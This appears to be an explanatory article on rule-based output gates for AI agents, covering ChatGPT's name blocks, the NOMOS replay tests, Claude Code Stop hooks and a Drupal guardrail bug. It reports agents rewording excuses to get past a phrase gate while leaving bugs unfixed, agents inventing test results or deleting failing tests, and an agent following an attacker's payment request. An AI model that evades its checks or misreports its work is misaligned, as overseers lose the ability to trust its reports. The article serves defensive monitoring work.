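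Some of these blocks probably began with real failures. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, had been arrested for bribery. Hood threatened to sue, and about a month later a Techdirt reader noticed that ChatGPT broke when his name came up. A rule that matches his name blocks every statement, true or false, about anyone who has that name.

Once the block on the name David Mayer was gone, ChatGPT replied that the name could refer to several people, according to Entrepreneur. One David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023, had already suffered from the same kind of name matching because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used the name as an alias. The match disrupted the professor's travel, bank payments and academic correspondence. OpenAI wouldn't say whether this was related to ChatGPT's block.

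A narrower rule would do less damage. It could block "Brian Hood" only if "arrested" or "bribery" appears in the same sentence. But it would still block the true sentence "ChatGPT falsely claimed that Brian Hood had been arrested for bribery", which a user might well ask about.

*Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, OpenAI's current help page on privacy requests, describes a case-by-case decision based on whether the information is accurate, how old it is, and whether it relates to the person's public role. A regular expression can't assess these factors. It could enforce the resulting decision by matching a string that belongs to one person, such as a phone number, but matching a name would work poorly because different people can share it.

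Attackers can also exploit blocked strings, a risk that Entrepreneur attributes to Ars Technica. For instance, someone could put one of the blocked names in a web page so that ChatGPT fails whenever it repeats that part of the page.

### Replaying rules over good runs

An operator can find many bad rules before release by running them on recorded responses that had seemed fine. Each match is either a false alarm or a failure that everyone overlooked.

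*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used this test on rules for an agent's actions. Its system uses a language model to turn a company's written policy into rules that allow or refuse each tool call. Before switching the rules on, the system applies them to recordings of the agent working without rules and counts the calls each rule would have refused in successful runs.

One policy for a phone company required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The system turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule passed every check on its form, but in the replay it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. About half of the successful runs included such a request, so releasing the rule would have disrupted many of them.

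The same condition was also attached to another tool, which restores suspended phone lines, and there it refused none of 44 calls. Yu and colleagues therefore repair each rule-tool pair separately. In a response gate, the equivalent pair is a pattern and the part of the text it searches, so the operator should record where each match occurs.

Yu and colleagues flag a rule only if it would refuse at least 90 percent of the calls in successful runs. This check catches a rule that is backwards, but not one that is too broad. For an airline, the system produced a rule against modifying the cheapest tickets that also refused cabin-only changes, which the policy allows. The check didn't flag it. A set of handwritten rules had the same mistake, so comparing the two sets didn't reveal it either.

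A response gate needs a far lower limit on false alarms. Even a rule that flags 2 percent of good responses can produce more false alarms than catches, so the operator should read every match in the replay. The operator should use the replay to reject rules like the one Mohammadi added, which flagged 27 of 47 apparently good runs by a real agent.

Skipping this step can leave an agent unable to do much of its ordinary work. In simulated workplace-chat tasks, Yu and colleagues found that one rule never fired because it looked at the wrong field, and their system replaced it with a broader one. Attacks that got an action through fell from 15 of 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 57.1 to 14.3 percent. They hadn't run the replay on those tasks.

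Replaying recorded runs has limits. A successful run can contain a bad step that did no harm, so some of the gate's matches will be correct. The recording also continues as if nothing had been blocked, whereas a live agent would act differently after a block.

Rare strings are a bigger problem. If a name appears in one response in a million, a replay of 10,000 responses has a 1 percent chance of including it, so a rule on "David Mayer" would probably have passed. When a rule matches nothing in the replay, the operator learns nothing about its false alarms. For a rule on a name, searching for other people with that name would be more useful.

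### Writing a repair message

If the gate sends a response back to the model, the repair message has to explain what to change. jakelin warns that an agent told only to keep going may loop without getting closer to passing, and recommends returning the error from the failed check. codingwithroby, in *The Stop Hook That Won’t Let Claude Lie to You*, advises phrasing the message as an instruction rather than a complaint.

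For the "all tests pass" rule, a poor message would be "Blocked: unsupported completion claim." This one is better:

> You wrote that all tests pass, but the response shows no test output. Run the full suite and report the result, including any failures. If you can't run it, say so.

The last sentence gives the agent an honest way to pass when the tests won't run. Without one, the agent may find it easiest to invent the output. The operator should check that the rule accepts an honest response. It accepts "I couldn't run the suite, so I don't know whether all tests pass" because it exempts "whether".

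A repair message can do harm if the block was wrong. The stop-phrase guard's message, "Do not ask. Keep going.", is reasonable for an agent that keeps stopping halfway through its work. But if the agent had asked whether to delete the customer records, the same message could lead it to delete them without approval.

A `Stop` script can return its feedback as added context instead of an error. Anthropic recommends phrasing this context as plain facts, because text that resembles a system command can trigger Claude's defences against planted instructions. Claude may then show the text to the user instead of acting on it.

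Some evidence suggests that agents can recover from a block. In the airline tasks, Yu and colleagues refused 226 calls, each time returning an error that named the rule and the policy clause behind it. The share of runs that completed the task without breaking any of a separate set of handwritten rules rose from 32.4 to 47.6 percent. In retail tasks it rose from 41.0 to 47.8 percent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared if one confirmation from the customer could cover several changes. The tests blocked actions by a small open-weight model, so the figures don't show how often a better model would correct a blocked response.

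### Loops, flags and caps

A gate blocks forever if the model can't write anything that will pass. The condition may be impossible to meet, for example when the gate requires tests to pass and they depend on a service that is down, or the gate itself may be faulty. Mensch's *Cap your AI assistant's retry storms before the gate becomes the problem* describes gates that kept blocking Claude Code because of a file's timestamp. A pattern gate can also keep blocking an agent that mentions its own correction, since "I've removed the question 'Should I continue?'" matches the same pattern again.

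Claude Code has two protections against a loop of repeated blocks. One is a flag, `stop_hook_active`, which is set when the agent is already continuing because of an earlier block. Many scripts allow the response whenever the flag is set, which prevents a loop but means the gate never checks the second version.

The other protection is a cap on continuations. After eight in a row, Claude Code overrides the next block and ends the turn. According to Anthropic, the count resets each time Claude calls a tool, so an agent that reruns a test that cannot pass before every attempt to stop will never reach the cap. Mensch writes that the cap prevents endless loops, but it doesn't prevent this one, so the script should keep its own count for the turn.

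A limit of two or three retries is probably enough for most pattern gates. Suppose 1 blocked response in 100 has hit a faulty rule that nothing can satisfy, and each retry fails 30 percent of the time for the other 99. After three retries, about 2.7 of those 99 will still be blocked, along with the one that hit the faulty rule. After eight retries, fewer than 0.01 of the 99 are expected to remain, so a response that is still blocked has almost certainly hit a faulty rule.

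When retries run out, Claude Code delivers the response even though it failed the check. A script can attach a warning for the user, and it should log the case because the logs are a good place to look for broken rules.

### Gates that fail silently

A gate that never blocks may not be noticed as quickly as one that blocks permanently. Drupal, free software for building websites, has a module that connects a site to language models and can check text against regular expressions. In March 2026, ajv009 reported in *RegexpGuardrail::processOutput() unconditionally returns a PassResult* (2026) that the module's function for checking responses passed every response without using the operator's pattern.

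A ready-made configuration relied on this check to catch email addresses, phone numbers, payment card numbers and bank account numbers, and was described as protecting both requests and responses. The check on requests did work, so an operator who tested the configuration by typing in an email address would have seen it blocked and might have assumed that responses were covered too.

The function returned the same result for unchecked responses as for clean ones. If it had returned "not checked" for the unchecked ones, other software could have raised an alarm.

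Small mistakes can disable a Claude Code gate. Every program returns a number, called an exit code, when it finishes. Claude Code treats 2 as a block. It treats 1, the usual sign of failure on Unix systems, as a script error and lets the response through unless the script has also printed a valid instruction to block. Mensch describes any non-zero code as a block, so this is easy to get wrong. A gate can also fail if the operator's shell prints a startup greeting before the script's instruction to block, because Claude Code then treats all the output as ordinary text.

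Time limits can cause the same problem. Knowledge Space publishes a `Stop` script that runs a project's tests and blocks the response if they fail. If the tests take longer than two minutes, the script crashes and the response isn't blocked, so a project's gate could stop working as its test suite grows.

The operator can detect most such faults by regularly sending a known bad response through the whole live system and checking that the gate blocks it. Testing only the pattern would miss a fault like the one in the Drupal case, where the pattern was never used. A sudden drop to zero matches is also a reason to check the gate before concluding that the model has improved.

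If the software allows it, the operator must also choose whether to deliver or block responses while the gate is broken. Delivering them all lets every failure through, while blocking them all also withholds every good response, or 49 for each failure at a base rate of 2 percent. At that rate, blocking is worthwhile only if one failure does more harm than 49 missing responses. That might be true of a leaked card number, but not of an opening compliment. Anthropic has already chosen delivery for Claude Code's `Stop` event.

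### The same behaviour in other words

Even a gate that works properly can teach the agent which words to avoid. Knowledge Space describes a script that blocked "pre-existing" as an excuse for leaving a bug unfixed. The model then wrote that the bug "falls into a separate refactor". When that phrase was blocked, it wrote "deferred for a future session", and when that was blocked too, it wrote "outside the current changeset". The bug remained unfixed each time.

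This is a practitioner's account with no counts, so it shows that rewording can happen but not how often. The stop-phrase guard's log doesn't show how often either, because the script checked only the first attempt to stop in each turn.

The effect could be large. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 responses, 100 of which are failures, and a gate blocks 60 of those failures with no false alarms. The agent then corrects 42 of the blocked responses and rewords the other 18.

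| What happened to the failure | Number | Delivered as a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| No rule matched it | 40 | Yes |
| Blocked, then reworded | 18 | Yes |
| Blocked, then corrected | 42 | No |

The user receives 58 failures, none of which match the rules. The operator's log shows 60 blocks, each followed by a version that passed, so the gate appears to have fixed everything it caught. Rerunning the rules on the delivered responses will again produce no matches.

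With coverage c, base rate b and a share w of blocked failures that the model rewords, the share of all responses that reach the user as failures is:

delivered failures = b × (1 − c × (1 − w))

The failure rate after the gate is 0.1 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7), or 5.8 percent, so the gate's effective coverage is 42 percent instead of 60. If the gate had discarded the 60 blocked responses instead of sending them back for another attempt, 40 failures would have remained among 940 responses, or 4.3 percent, but users would have received no answer in 60 cases.

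An operator can measure w, the share of replacements that keep the blocked behaviour, by saving each blocked response with its replacement and having someone review the pairs. If 18 of 60 replacements keep the behaviour, the true share is probably between 20 and 43 percent. The reviewer should count wrongly blocked responses separately, because when a bad rule blocks a good response, rewording it to get past the rule is the best the agent can do.

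The repair message probably affects how the agent revises a blocked response. An agent can obey "Don't call failures pre-existing" by changing a word. "Run the failing test on the code as it stood before this session, and report the result" should help more, because the test would show whether the failure was already there, although an agent can still report the result falsely.

A gate doesn't retrain the model, but a model trained against a detector can learn to evade it while keeping the behaviour the detector was meant to remove.

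### Logging without blocking, and reading what passes

A log-only rule records a match but still delivers the response, so the agent has no reason to reword it. However, every failure reaches the user, and the rule still doesn't count failures worded in new ways.

Log-only rules can also help measure what blocking achieves. The operator can randomly assign half of all sessions to a gate that blocks and half to one that only logs, and then have people read delivered responses from both without knowing which is which. In the example above, they would find failures in about 10 percent of responses from the log-only half and 5.8 percent from the blocking half. The difference is the reduction in failures that the gate causes, however the model achieved it. Reading 500 responses from each half would detect a difference of that size about 70 percent of the time.

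Someone should regularly read responses that pass the gate, because only a reader can find failures that no rule matches. If 5.8 percent of delivered responses are failures, a random sample of 50 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. If only 2 percent of responses are failures before the gate, and the gate performs equally well, about 1.2 percent of delivered responses are failures. The sample then has to be about 260 for the same 95 percent chance.

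Replacements are worth reading at a higher rate than other responses because they fail more often. In the example, 18 of the 60 replacements are failures (30 percent), compared with 40 of the other 940 responses (4.3 percent), so an hour spent reading replacements would turn up about seven times as many failures as an hour spent on the others. The operator still needs the random sample because most failures are in responses that were never blocked.

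To judge a claim such as "all tests pass", the reader also needs the session record, which takes much longer to go through.

### Checks on the work itself

A program can catch some failures by checking the work instead of the wording. In an example Anthropic gives for Claude Code, a program runs the project's tests whenever an agent tries to mark a task as complete, and doesn't allow it if they fail. How the agent describes a failing test doesn't affect the result.

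codingwithroby publishes a similar script for the `Stop` event. Like the one from Knowledge Space, it allows the response immediately if `stop_hook_active` is set. Both scripts therefore run the tests only on the first attempt to stop. If the agent goes back to work, fixes nothing and stops again, the response goes out with the tests still failing. Replacing the flag with a count of, say, three attempts would make the check stricter without risking an endless loop.

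A passing test suite doesn't prove that the work is right. codingwithroby acknowledges that such a gate catches an agent that stops too early but misses one that has written broken tests. An agent could also pass by deleting the test that fails. To guard against this, Knowledge Space asks for a test that fails before the fix and passes after it, along with a run of the full suite. It also has a second agent read the changes without seeing the first agent's account of them. This makes an empty test less likely to get through, but it requires another model call, and the second agent can be wrong too.

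Operators also need a way for agents to leave a bug unfixed for a good reason. In Knowledge Space's system, the agent records the bug in a file with one of five permitted reasons, such as missing data or a fix that affects more than ten files. A script blocks the response if an open bug has no permitted reason.

That script also fails silently. Its regular expression looks for a permitted reason anywhere after an open bug, including in the entries for other bugs, so one valid reason at the end of the file excuses every bug above it. Even if the pattern were fixed, the script would check only that the agent had written a permitted reason. An agent that used to write "pre-existing" could write "scope-explosion" instead, and someone would have to look at the bug to tell whether that was true.

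Checks on actions can leave similar gaps. Yu and colleagues tested a rule that allowed payments only to people the user had named or had paid before. It stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent followed the attacker's request to pay someone the user had paid before. The rule allowed these payments because it checked who received the money, not whether the user wanted to send it.

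None of these checks works for flattery or needless requests for permission. To catch those, the operator has to rely on people reading a sample of responses, or on a model trained to judge responses that people have checked against such a sample.
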